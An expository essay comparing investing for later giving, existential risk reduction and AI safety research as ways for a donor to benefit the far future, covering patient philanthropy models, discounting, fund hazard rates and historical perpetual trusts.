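# Investing in capital, existential risk reduction or AI safety research as ways to benefit the far future

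## The question and the terms it uses

A donor has $1,000 to give and cares equally about people no matter when they live. The donor wants to help people in the far future, which here means the period starting about a century from now. One option is to invest the money and leave it for a later generation to use. Another is to spend it now on making human extinction, or an equally permanent catastrophe, less likely. A third is to fund research on making advanced AI safe, where advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work people are paid to do.

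The debate ran on blogs from 2008. That year, the economist Robin Hanson claimed that compound interest makes it cheap to help people in the very distant future, and Yudkowsky criticized the practice of valuing a benefit less because it comes later (*Against discount rates*, 2008). Economists and philosophers took up the debate from about 2018. One of them, Trammell, published a model in which patient funders invest everything they own for long periods (*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, 2021). The disagreement continues in posts such as Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025).

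### What "investing in capital" can mean

Capital is machines, buildings, software and other things made for use in production, together with financial claims on them, such as shares and bonds. "Investing in capital" can therefore describe three quite different acts, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

The donor may save the money. A foundation or other charitable fund buys shares and reinvests the gains, and its trustees spend the total decades or centuries later. This is called investing to give later, or patient philanthropy. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in the podcast episode *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*, take the same $1,000 and a return of 5% a year. It grows to about $131,500 after a century (they round this to $125,000) and about $17 million after two. The donor passes on purchasing power, a claim on whatever the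 economy of that time produces.

Saving may also add to the world's productive capital. A commenter on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a 2013 post about Hanson's argument on the forum LessWrong, points out that money does not grow by sitting in a vault. A bank lends the deposit to people with projects, so the saver lets the bank and its borrowers choose how to use it. If they build a factory that nobody would otherwise have built, people gain from it whether or not the donor's fund lasts. But $1,000 of saving need not add $1,000 of capital. A donor who buys existing shares gives the money to the seller, who may spend it on a holiday. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) lists patient philanthropy and accelerating growth as separate ways to help the far future. This seems right, because a fund can gain a larger share of the world's wealth without the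 total growing.

A donor can also pay for something specific that should last, such as a sea wall or a seed bank. The same commenter thought that the only literal way to invest in the distant future was a project with small benefits now and a massive one later, and doubted that anyone knew of a project whose benefits would come more than a century out. Infrastructure is also the most exposed to obsolescence, the loss of an asset's value because something better replaces it rather than because it wears out. Trustees can sell their shares in a declining industry, but they couldn't sell a canal that has lost its traffic for much, so the claim that rapid technological change makes capital obsolete applies more strongly to infrastructure than to shares.

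### Risk, safety and time

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it. *The Long-Term Future*, an introductory article on the effective altruism website, uses "extinction risk" for the narrower category that covers only extinction.

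AI safety research tries to make advanced AI systems do what is good for people. Some of this research, for example, looks for ways to tell whether a system has learned the goal its designers meant or a different goal that looked the same in training. The older name for the central aim is "friendly AI". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, still used that name in 2013 when it set out the case for such research as a form of charity. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define the field slightly differently, as research to ensure that AI systems do what we intend them to do. A system that did what a dictator intended would meet their definition but not the broader aim of doing what is good for people. Greaves and MacAskill treat policy work, such as getting countries and companies to cooperate, as a separate strand.

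The real return is the yearly gain on an investment after inflation. A fund that grows by 7% while prices rise by 2% has a real return of about 5%. A hazard rate is the chance per year that something ends. A fund with a hazard rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) consider a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. It seems clear to them that one should save the two. Someone with a pure time preference of only 1% a year would have to disagree, because the ninety extra years would reduce the combined weight of the two later victims to about 0.8 times that of the earlier one. The donor here has no pure time preference, but there are still ordinary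 reasons to prefer a dollar today to a dollar later. People may be richer later and so gain less from each extra dollar, or the money may never reach them.

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. A donor who ranks options this way is indifferent between saving one life for certain and having a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Not everyone accepts that, and *The Long-Term Future* concedes that any amount of risk aversion weakens the case for acting on the very long term.

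### One measure for the three options

To compare the options the donor needs a common unit, and the most convenient is the expected number of lives saved (or their equivalent in well-being) per dollar. A dollar in a fund that pays out after T years is worth

P(humanity survives) × P(the fund survives) × (1 + r)^T × the good one dollar does at time T

where r is the real return. "Survives" has to mean, for the fund, that trustees still hold the money and still use it for the donor's purpose.

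Suppose r is 5%, the annual hazard rate is 0.1% for humanity and 1% for the fund, and the donor waits a century. These numbers are invented but not unreasonable. Each dollar then becomes 0.90 × 0.37 × 131.5, or about 44 expected dollars. If the fund's hazard rate is 5% instead, the result is 70 cents, less than the donor started with. Waiting increases the expected amount only if the return exceeds roughly the sum of the two hazard rates.

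How much good the 44 dollars can do depends on what a dollar will buy by then. If the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 4% a year on top of inflation, the 44 dollars will do less good than one dollar does today. There is some reason to expect that cost to rise more slowly than investments grow. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, a post about the "rate of pure time preference" (RPTP), points out that impatient investors help to set market interest rates. If investments return 7% a year and investors discount their own future welfare by 2% a year, the cost of welfare rises by only 5% a year, and a perfectly patient donor does 2% more good by waiting a year.

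Advanced AI could change most of these factors at once. Alexander, in *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013), weighed Hanson's advice against his own expectation of a technological "singularity" within about a century. Such an event might kill everyone, which lowers the chance that humanity survives to receive the money. It might instead go so well that nobody needs malaria nets, in which case a dollar donated later would do almost no good. The chance to influence the singularity may also be a charitable opportunity that exists now but will be gone in fifty years.

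The factors are also correlated, so multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. AI that does most paid work might raise the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, and so make funds enormous when people need them least. Suppose there is an even chance of a boom, in which the fund grows a thousandfold and each dollar does a thousandth as much good as now, and of no boom, in which the fund grows tenfold and each dollar does as much good as now. Multiplying the averages gives about 250 times the good of giving today, but the correct expected value is 5.5 times. Some donors try to benefit from correlation through mission hedging, which means holding assets that pay most in the situations where charitable money would do most good.

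For money spent on reducing existential risk, the measure is

the fall in the probability of catastrophe × the value of the future

This is the form of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a minute reduction in extinction risk has a very high expected value. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest is 10^14, or 100 trillion, which corresponds to ten billion people per century for a million years. According to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a typical species lasts roughly a million years, and the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion. On the 10^14 estimate, lowering extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives.

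Any estimate of the future's value depends on an assumption about later extinction risk. If humanity faced an extinction risk of 0.1% a year forever, it could expect to last about a thousand more years, and the future would hold about 10^11 lives rather than 10^14. The estimate also depends on ethics. Greaves and colleagues grant that extinction would not be so bad on a view that values making lives good but not making more good lives.

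AI safety research can do everything that other risk reduction does, with a further possible gain:

(the fall in the probability of catastrophe × the value of the future) + (P(humanity survives) × the improvement in the future if it does)

The added term stands for trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is at each later time, as opposed to reaching the same future sooner. For example, two civilisations might last equally long and have the same number of people, but one might be far happier throughout. MIRI took this distinction from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that making a small positive trajectory change may be much easier than preventing a catastrophe. MIRI added that the values built into a superintelligent machine may override every other influence on the far future. If humanity is very likely to survive anyway, making its future 1% better is worth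 about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The term also matters to people who are not troubled by extinction as such, which is why Greaves and colleagues point to AI. Either term can be negative if the research backfires.

### Where the comparison turns

How investing compares with AI safety spending depends on what the fund eventually buys. Suppose the trustees spend it on ordinary aid. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at around $4,000, so the donor's $1,000, multiplied by 44 and spent at today's prices, saves about 11 people. They also estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on the dangers of advanced AI would lower existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. With 10^14 future lives, that is one life saved per dollar, or a thousand for the donor. But the 0.001 figure is a judgment, and they acknowledge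 that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. If it is a hundred times too high, the donor's $1,000 saves about 10 lives when spent on AI safety, slightly fewer than the fund saves.

But the trustees might later spend the money on reducing existential risk. Greaves and colleagues suggest a fund of this kind, which would pay out when a good opportunity to shape the long term arises, such as the period just before advanced AI comes into wide use. The value of the future then affects both options and largely cancels out, so the donor no longer needs to know whether 10^14 or 10^24 people will live. The choice depends on how much risk a dollar removes now, how much it will remove later, and whether the fund's growth makes up for the difference and for the danger that the money arrives too late.

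The comparison therefore depends on the real return, the hazard rates of the fund and of humanity, the good that a dollar does at different dates, the reduction in risk that a dollar buys, the value of the future, and how far AI safety research can improve that future. Some of these are more uncertain than others. Over a century, a real return of 2% multiplies money by 7 and one of 7% multiplies it by 868, a difference of about two orders of magnitude. The estimates of the future population in Greaves and MacAskill run from 10^14 to 10^24, a difference of ten orders of magnitude. There is no past record of catastrophes caused or averted from which to estimate even a range for the reduction in risk per dollar spent on AI safety.

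## The case for investing now and giving later

*A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes in full a short argument that Hanson made in 2008. He assumes that money can earn a real return of 2% a year, which is modest by stock market standards, and can keep earning it for 12,000 years. That would multiply the money by about 10^103. Even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that people that far in the future exist and receive the money, the expected multiple is still 10^100. Hanson argues that anyone who cared even the tiniest bit about those people would be eager to help them at such a price. Since few people try, he infers that hardly anyone cares. He attributes the apparent concern for the far future in politics to a "paternalistic itch", a wish to control later generations rather than enrich them.

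That conclusion is about psychology and is not investment advice. The argument in the 2013 post goes in the opposite direction. Its writer did care about the far future, and so promised to set aside blocks of money and time for people 12,000 years from now unless somebody raised a good objection. A commenter replied with a long list of charitable funds that had not lasted, and the writer conceded.

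Both uses of the argument need the same premises, and two of them are weak. Hanson applies the 1 in 1,000 only once, but a fund can fail in any year, so the risk compounds just as the interest does. The 12,000 years of growth are also implausible. A googol dollars would be about 10^20 dollars for every atom in the observable universe, and real wealth can't grow that large. A problem also arises within a few centuries because, as another commenter pointed out, a fund that only keeps pace with the world economy stays the same fraction of it. A donor's $1,000 is one part in 80 billion of an $80 trillion economy, and that share would be the same after everyone had become much richer.

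Hanson's *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* makes the same case with a thought experiment. A hole in space opens onto another Earth, full of people much like us. Small objects can pass from our side to theirs, and each arrives as a million copies, so the giver gives up a millionth of what those people gain. Hanson asks how tempted readers would be to throw things in, and how small the multiplier would have to be before they were indifferent.

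He then varies the case. The gift might go to a random person, to a government that controls the far side of the hole, or to people the giver can pick out by simple descriptions such as "poor". The hole might work only one time in a thousand but deliver a thousand times as much when it does. The giver might be unable to see the other people and have only good theoretical reasons to think they are there. The giver might also study one of their problems and send a report, though a million copies would help no more than one. Advice written today for the people of 2500 is like the report because it earns no interest.

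The parable leaves out economic growth. People on the far side of the hole are no richer than we are, but real investments earn interest while the economy around them grows. At 2% a year, money takes about 700 years to multiply a millionfold. If incomes grow at the same rate, the recipients will be a million times as rich as we are, and a million gold coins will mean about as much to them as one coin means to us. Hanson's real example is smaller. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston for 200 years, and the two funds grew 35-fold and 76-fold after inflation, which is about 2% a year.

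Yudkowsky's *Against discount rates*, published the same month, argued that it isn't 5% more important for a poor family to have clean water in 2008 than for a similar family to have it in 2009. Someone who really discounted at 5% a year would spare one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later as a result. The same person would burn more than 1.2 billion people to death today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. Yudkowsky accepted discounts that account for inflation, better uses of the money or the risk of catastrophe, so he did not object to compound interest. Hanson was inferring what people value from what they do, while Yudkowsky was writing about what they ought to value. But someone who agrees with Yudkowsky needs a reason to give money away today when it could grow.

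### Why a patient donor can profit

Trammell's more careful version starts from the question of why investments pay a return at all. Economists often answer with the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the real return, δ (delta) is investors' rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of their consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar does them half as much good when η = 1 and a quarter as much when η = 2. The rule is named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, although Duarte, in a co-written history of it, finds that it did not originate in Ramsey's 1928 paper.

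Investors want compensation for waiting and for needing the money less once they are richer. If they discount by 2% a year for impatience, grow 2% richer each year and have η = 1, they will want a return of 4%. A dollar also does less good for recipients as they get richer, so the donor counts a loss of 2% a year if recipients' incomes grow as fast as investors' do. But the donor doesn't discount for impatience, and so gains about 2% a year by waiting, equal to the investors' rate of impatience. Over a century, this multiplies the good done by about seven. If all investors were as patient as the donor, the return would be 2% and waiting would gain nothing.

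In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell uses land to illustrate how impatient people sell claims on the distant future cheaply. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so ownership from year 100 onward costs the remaining 10%. If the pattern holds, ownership from year 200 onward costs 1% of the full price.

There are reasons to expect less than the full 2%. The rule depends on simplifying assumptions, which Greaves surveys in *Discounting for climate change*. Part of the return on shares compensates investors for bearing risk rather than for waiting, so a donor can't infer investors' impatience directly from stock market returns. The growth term is also an average, and Tarsney objects in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that the passage of time is a poor proxy for people getting richer. For a donor, waiting gains the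 whole 4% if the fund's eventual recipients are as poor as the poor are today, but it may gain nothing if they escape poverty faster than investors grow rich.

### How much to spend each year

Trammell works out what share of the fund a donor should spend each year if nobody else funds the same cause. The donor has a budget B, earns a return r and discounts at their own rate δ. Even for a donor with no pure time preference, δ is above zero because humanity might not survive to benefit. According to MacAskill's survey *When should an effective altruist donate?*, the British government's Stern Review of climate economics used 0.1% a year for that possibility. The parameter η now describes how quickly good projects run out, so with η = 1, doubling the year's spending halves the good that one more dollar does.

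The best plan makes an extra dollar equally valuable whenever the donor spends it. A dollar held until time t becomes e^(rt) dollars. Each of them does good in proportion to x_t^(−η), where x_t is total spending at that time, and the donor discounts the result by e^(−δt). For the product of the three to be the same at every date, spending has to grow at a steady rate:

x_t = x_0 × e^((r − δ)t/η)

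The plan also has to use up the budget exactly. Discounted at r, all the spending from now to the end of time adds up to x_0 divided by r − (r − δ)/η. Setting this equal to B gives the share to spend in the first year:

x_0 / B = (rη − r + δ) / η

The same share applies in every later year. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the formula in this notation; Trammell writes γ for η.

With η = 1, the formula reduces to δ. A donor with $1,000 and a δ of 0.1% spends $1 in the first year, and a donor with a δ of 2% spends $20. If both funds earn 5%, compounded continuously, the patient donor has about $134,000 after a century and gives $134 a year. The less patient donor has about $20,000 but gives more, about $400 a year. The patient donor's yearly giving overtakes the other's only around year 158.

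The return r drops out when η = 1 because its two effects cancel. A higher return makes each saved dollar buy more later, but it also makes the donor richer and so able to afford more now. A steady rise in the cost of doing good acts like a lower return, so it drops out too.

The advice to save nearly everything depends heavily on η. If good projects run out faster, so that η = 2, the donor with a δ of 0.1% and a return of 5% should spend 2.55% a year, about 25 times as much as when η = 1. Large American foundations spend close to their legal minimum of 5%, but when η = 1, that rate is right only for a donor who discounts at 5% a year.

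### When other funders are impatient

Most donors share their cause with governments and other charities, most of which want to spend sooner. Even donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with given resources, disagree about whether a benefit counts for less just because it comes later. In a survey that Trammell cites, 44% of the 377 people who answered a question about this reported no pure time preference, while 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more.

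Trammell models two funders of the same public good, one more patient than the other, each with a fixed budget. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date while the patient funder only saves, and the patient funder pays for everything after that. The impatient funder has already paid for the best projects of the early years, so the patient funder prefers to fund years in which nobody else will be giving.

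With η = 1, equal budgets, and discount rates of 2% and 0.1%, the impatient funder pays for about 150 years before the patient one spends anything, if both commit to a schedule at the start. If the impatient funder can instead move first, knowing that the patient one will take over whenever the money runs out, it does better by spending faster, and its money runs out after about 110 years. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. A patient funder who starts with a millionth as much as the impatient one waits about 800 years.

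These dates depend heavily on the assumption that budgets are fixed. In the model, the impatient funder eventually runs out of money, and the patient funder's first dollars then do enormous good because nobody else is paying for the cause. But real governments collect new taxes every year, and new donors keep appearing. If impatient money never runs out, there may be no period without funding for the patient funder to fill, and there is less to gain from waiting for one.

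In the model, though, Trammell finds that as a patient funder's share of the total approaches zero, a law forcing it to pay out a minimum each year becomes nearly as bad for it as losing the whole fund. Such laws have been proposed for donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor tax relief at once and pay charities later. Americans held almost $150 billion in them around 2020. Critics accuse the holders of hoarding, and a bill introduced in the Senate in 2021 would have required faster payouts. Trammell replies that saving can be a sensible response to other people's haste.

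*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) adds that a patient donor can subsidise impatient funders to spend later. To give an invented example, the donor could promise to match whatever those funders give thirty years from now. The paper concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. It applies this conclusion to efforts to improve the long-term future as well as to aid for people alive now.

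COVID-19 was an early test of the advice to invest now and give later. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that most of the damage would fall within a few years, so governments and impatient donors had good reason to pay for the response. He said a patient donor should keep waiting until they could fund much larger preparations, or until a crisis came whose effects would last unusually long.

### Learning before spending

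Trammell expects future donors to know much more than today's donors about how to do good. A donor in 1820 who wanted to prevent malaria deaths could not have chosen bed nets, because nobody knew how the disease spread. Development economics is only a few decades old and has already changed its methods several times, and research on how to influence the very long term is even newer. Trammell also thinks the present is unlikely to be the best time to act, just as the needy person a donor happens to pass in the street is unlikely to be the one who could make the best use of the money.

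A donor who waits may gain more from learning where to give than from investment returns. MacAskill compares the roughly $3,500 it takes to save a life with bed nets with the roughly $7 million the American government spends to save one more life at home. A donor who switches from the second to the first does 2,000 times as much good with the same money. A fund earning 5% would grow only 4.3 times in thirty years, and would need about 156 years to grow 2,000 times. MacAskill suspects that the growth of the money, which gets most of the attention, is the least important consideration. That is plausible over thirty years but much less obvious over two centuries, when the same 5% return multiplies the fund 17,000 times.

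Waiting can do more good than giving now, even when the usual opportunities are getting worse. MacAskill calls this strategy "watch then pounce". Suppose the best project today does one unit of good per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a project twice as good turns up, and if none does, the best available project gets 20% worse. After seven years, the chance that the better project has appeared is 52%, so a donor who waits for it can expect 1.04 units per dollar, even without interest. If the donor can wait indefinitely, this approaches 2. The strategy still beats giving now unless the yearly chance of losing the fund exceeds about 9%.

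However, some of the best giving opportunities are temporary. Eradicating smallpox cost about $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, or about $27 each. A donor who waited until 1990 to learn more would have missed that chance. Some learning also requires spending. Donors paid for the trials that showed which aid programmes work, and a new charity can't produce evidence about its methods until someone funds it. This is a reason to give some money to research and experiments now and keep the rest.

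Some people also cite cluelessness as a reason to wait. Cluelessness is being unable to tell whether an act will do more good than harm once all its long-run effects are counted. A gift that saves children's lives also changes population, politics and economic growth for centuries, and those changes might do more good or more harm than the good of saving the lives. A donor who can't judge these effects may prefer to leave the money to people in the future who can.

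Investing also has unforeseeable effects, on markets and on whoever controls the fund, so waiting does not avoid the problem of cluelessness. Trustees in 2300 will also face a long future, and the side effects of their grants will be as hard to trace as those of ours are now. Cluelessness supports waiting only if the uncertainty will shrink with time. Later donors will know whether a particular technology turned out to be dangerous, but they probably won't know how saving one child will change the politics of the thirtieth century. The case for waiting is also weaker if the decisive moment comes soon, as it might with advanced AI.

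### Richer people are harder to help

Bouchard's December 2025 critique illustrates the worry that doing good will become more expensive. A donor who gives $10 billion now to top-rated health charities, at no more than $5,500 per life, saves at least 1,818,000 people. A donor who instead invests the money at 7% a year for a century has $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, and saving a life there costs $7.5 million, that fund saves only 1,157,000 people, 36% fewer.

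For that to happen, the cost of saving a life must rise about 1,360-fold, or 7.5% a year, which is slightly more than the fund earns. Incomes would rise much less, since no country's income per head is as low as a thousandth of America's. Costs can rise faster than incomes because the deaths that are cheapest to prevent, such as those from malaria, disappear first. Bouchard acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how fast the poorest countries grow.

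*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* reaches the opposite answer for cash gifts. It assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income (the η = 1 case again). Income at the world's tenth percentile has grown by 2.62% a year over the last 35 years, while shares have returned about 5.2% a year over the last 125. At those rates, a dollar invested for a century does about 12 times as much good as a dollar given today. A reader objected in a comment on the post that the best charities may soon have all the money they can use. The reply was that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, rated three charities as 5 to 10 times better than cash in 2015 and seven as 5 to 15 times better in 2018. Three years is a short record, but good opportunities did not disappear during that time.

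Bouchard's donor also has the fund wait the full hundred years and still buy the same thing at the end. Sensible trustees who saw malaria vanishing could spend the money in year 40, or move to a cause where costs had risen less. As a commenter on Hanson's parable pointed out, expecting poverty to end within a century or two is a reason not to wait that long, but it isn't a reason to give today.

MacAskill guesses that the best giving opportunities will, on average, get worse over time, because rising wealth will worsen them faster than new technology and new organisations improve them. Many of philanthropy's greatest successes, such as the improved wheat of the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, are decades old. But some problems grow as the world gets richer. The United States raised 1.8 billion animals for food in 1960 and 9.2 billion in 2015. A donor who cares mainly about farmed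 animals therefore has less reason to fear that the problem will be nearly over by the time their fund pays out.

### Gifts made now also compound

Poor people who receive money can invest it themselves. Studies that MacAskill cites put the yearly return at 30% to 39% for unconditional cash transfers and 7% to 48% for iron roofs. If gifts kept growing at such rates for a century, they would outgrow any stock market fund.

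The high returns on gifts to poor families don't compound indefinitely, because nobody keeps reinvesting all the gains at those rates. A family with a new roof spends some of what it saves on food or school fees, and the benefits spread through the economy until they grow only as fast as the economy does, which MacAskill puts at about 2.25% a year. If a gift earns 20% a year for ten years and then grows at that slower rate, a dollar given today becomes about $46 of extra wealth after a century. A dollar that grows at 5% a year in a fund for ninety years, and then goes to people who earn 20% a year on it for the last ten, becomes about $500. Both gifts get ten years of 20% returns, so a donor doesn't lose those returns by waiting, provided that such opportunities still exist. These figures count only wealth, though, and leave out the meals and medicine that the early gift paid for along the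 way.

One exception favours giving now, which is when a charity raises money for other charities. It can turn one dollar into several, and if the new donors share the first donor's aims, they will go on to fund the same kinds of work. The first donor has in effect captured the return. MacAskill's example is Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded, which persuades people to pledge a tenth of their income. By its own lowest estimate, it raises $6 for the best charities for every dollar it receives. Returns like that can't last for long, because other donors will want them too and the organisation can use only a limited amount of money.

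Bouchard argues that if poor people received $10 billion today and put it in the same index fund a foundation would use, in a century they would own the same $8.68 trillion the foundation would have given them. They could also spend some of it earlier if they needed to. If they would rather spend the money than invest it, that is presumably because spending it does them more good. Bouchard asks whether they would want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for twenty years.

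In a reply under the post, Trammell said that people discount their own future and care less about their descendants than about themselves. The best choice for all the generations together is therefore more patient than the one the present generation would make. This follows from the premise that people matter equally whenever they live, but it requires the donor to overrule the poor about money meant for them. Anyone who objects to that will find the case for waiting weaker. The objection is much weaker against a fund for causes such as preventing extinction, because giving the money directly to the beneficiaries was never the alternative.

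### Values that drift

A donor who waits has to rely on someone's later judgment, possibly their own. People who plan to give in old age sometimes keep the money instead. MacAskill's remedy is a donor-advised fund, which can pay out only to charities. This prevents donors from spending the money on themselves, but they may still come to prefer worse charities.

MacAskill thinks donors should defer to their later selves if their values change through reflection and argument, but not if they change through bias or mental decline. For example, someone who becomes rich and then decides that rich people owe others nothing should probably have given earlier. Donors will find it hard to predict which kind of change they will undergo, and harder still to predict this for trustees who are not yet born.

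The trustees can also go wrong by not changing at all. Wiblin and colleagues mention the original charter of the Rhodes Scholarships, which limited them to white Christian men. In the comments on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, Gwern argued that a rigid charter keeps a fund on a course that may become useless or harmful, while a loose one lets later managers capture it. Conservative critics, for example, accuse the Ford Foundation's managers of turning its money to liberal ends.

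The spending formula can account for this through δ, which rises by one percentage point if the trustees have a 1% chance each year of turning permanently to worthless projects. With η = 1, a donor who would have spent 0.1% of the fund each year should then spend 1.1%. Any yearly chance of losing the money outright adds to δ in the same way. But waiting has a benefit if later trustees are likely to be wiser, because they would do more good with each dollar.

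### A rule that may never release the money

With η = 1 and δ = 0, the formula gives a spending share of zero, so a fund that follows it grows forever without helping anybody. With a return of 5% and a δ of 0.1%, the share turns negative when η falls below 0.98. As Trammell notes, there is then no optimal schedule. Whatever date the trustees pick for spending the money, a later date would do more good. Hanson's 12,000 years have the same problem, since 13,000 would be better.

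The difficulty comes from assuming that returns stay fixed forever and that the fund's opportunities never disappear. One response is that δ cannot really be zero, because humanity and the fund both face some risk every year. If η = 1, even a tiny δ makes the fund start paying out. This doesn't solve the problem when η is well below 1, because the extra return from waiting then outweighs any small risk.

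A firmer limit is that a fund can't outgrow the economy forever. Its share of the world's wealth would keep rising, and after enough centuries it would own most of it. Bouchard regards that as a danger to democracy and expects governments to outlaw such funds before they get so large. Trammell answers in the interview that if donors with good aims don't save for the distant future, people with other aims will, and will have more say over it.

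If the fund grew large enough, it would also lower the market return. In economic models where some people are more patient than others, the patient come to own a growing share of wealth, and interest rates fall as they lend to everyone else. In terms of the Ramsey rule, the impatience component of the market return would fall towards the donor's own δ, which would shrink the profit from waiting. A fund that large would have no reason to keep saving everything it earned.

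## How long a charitable fund can survive and grow

If a fund earns 2% a year after inflation and has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, its chance of lasting 12,000 years is 0.99^12,000, or about 4 × 10^-53. A fund that did last would have grown about 10^103-fold, so the expected value of each dollar invested is about 7 × 10^50 dollars. This expected value is multiplied by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 each year, so it keeps growing by almost 1% a year even as the fund's survival becomes less likely.

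At a higher hazard rate, a fund's expected value falls over time. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, replying to Hanson's argument for giving to people 12,000 years from now, cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, which implies a hazard rate of about 4.5% a year. With 2% growth, the fund's expected value then falls by 2.6% a year, so a dollar has an expected value of 7 cents after a century.

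Growth and hazard cancel out when

(1 + r) × (1 − h) = 1, or h = r / (1 + r)

where r is the real return and h the hazard rate. The break-even hazard is 1.96% for a return of 2%, 4.76% for 5% and 6.54% for 7%. So even Gwern's figure would not sink a fund that earned 5%, since a dollar would still be worth an expected $1.32 after a century. If the cost of doing good rises by 4% a year, however, the same fund breaks even at a hazard of just under 1%.

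Hanson's 1 in 1,000 chance of success over 12,000 years means a 0.06% chance of failing each year, and a fund with that risk would last about 1,700 years on average.

### Not knowing the hazard rate

Donors don't know a fund's true hazard rate, and this uncertainty lowers the effective rate over long periods. The climate economist Martin Weitzman showed that people who are unsure which constant discount rate is correct should discount the very far future at close to the lowest rate they think possible. The same reasoning applies to hazard rates. Suppose a donor thinks a fund's hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a year. The fund's chance of lasting a century is the average of 37% and 90%, or about 64%, equivalent to a known hazard of 0.45%. Over a thousand years the chance is 18%, equivalent to a hazard of 0.17%, and over 10,000 years the equivalent hazard is 0.107%. By then the chance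 of survival is almost exactly half what it would be if the hazard were known to be 0.1%, because nearly all funds that last that long have the lower hazard.

This works only if the annual hazard is unknown but fixed. If it switches at random between 1% and 0.1% from year to year, it averages 0.55%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.4% instead of 18%. Real funds probably lie in between, since a country's legal traditions persist for a long time but not for millennia.

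The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a similar calculation can give the opposite answer. Weitzman averaged present values, so the lowest possible rate dominates, but if future values are averaged instead, the highest rate dominates. Most economists who joined the debate reached conclusions close to Weitzman's, though for differing reasons. The puzzle has little effect on hazards, because averaging chances of survival is ordinary probability, but it does affect returns. If a fund is equally likely to earn 1% or 5%, its expected growth over 200 years is about 8,600-fold, almost all of it from the 5% case.

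Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, cited Weitzman's result in reply to Gwern. He argued that most of the expected value of a long-lived fund comes from the possibility that loss rates are very low, and that worlds with such low rates are easy to describe. His examples were a stable world government run by patient immortals and an automated legal system designed for extreme stability. Gwern answered that improbability has to work both ways, or the argument is just a Pascalian wager, a bet in which a huge prize outweighs any doubt about whether it exists.

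Suppose a donor is 99.9% sure that the hazard is 3% a year and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is 0.01%. With a 2% return, the expected value of a dollar after a thousand years is about $360,000, virtually all of it from the 0.1% possibility. The donor has no evidence for choosing between 0.1% and 0.0001% as the chance of the lower hazard, and the smaller number reduces the expected value to $360. Somebody who maximises expected value may accept this, but the same reasoning can then support other projects with a small chance of enormous influence, such as trying to make civilisation more likely to last long enough for anybody's money to compound. Shulman himself called the comparison questionable for that reason.

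### Funds that tried to last

In 1785 a French author mocked American optimism with a story about a "Fortunate Richard", who leaves money to grow for 500 years before it goes to charity. According to *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, the story gave Benjamin Franklin the idea for his bequests. The £1,000 he left to Philadelphia had grown to $2.3 million by 1990, a real return of 1.8% a year. The £1,000 he left to Boston earned only slightly more, 2.2% a year in real terms, but that was enough for it to reach $5 million.

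Franklin's funds survived but fell far behind the American economy. One reader calculated that £1,000 in Franklin's day was the same share of American output as about $380 million is now, so each fund's share of output fell to about 1% of what it had been. Some of this decline was deliberate, because the will released part of the money after the first century. Measured by unskilled wages, the original £1,000 was worth more than $2 million, so the Philadelphia fund could hire roughly as much labour after two centuries as when Franklin died.

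Beginning in the 1930s, the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen set up trusts meant to accumulate for centuries, including one that would mature for Hartwick College in 2936. A dollar that grows at 5% a year becomes more than 10^21 dollars after a thousand years. In 1961 the *New York Times* warned that the trusts' interest might eventually wreck the country's finances. Pennsylvania courts later found accumulation on this scale unreasonable and ordered trustees to pay out the income.

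Wellington Burt's estate, a family fortune rather than a charity, met no such resistance but still shrank. His heirs divided about $100 million after 92 years. Gwern, whose *‘perpetuities’ directory* collects reading on such funds, estimates that the estate started with the equivalent of $400 million, so it lost about 1.5% a year after inflation. It shrank even though the trustees invested in the United States during a period of exceptional growth, made only minor payments, and faced no scandal or confiscation.

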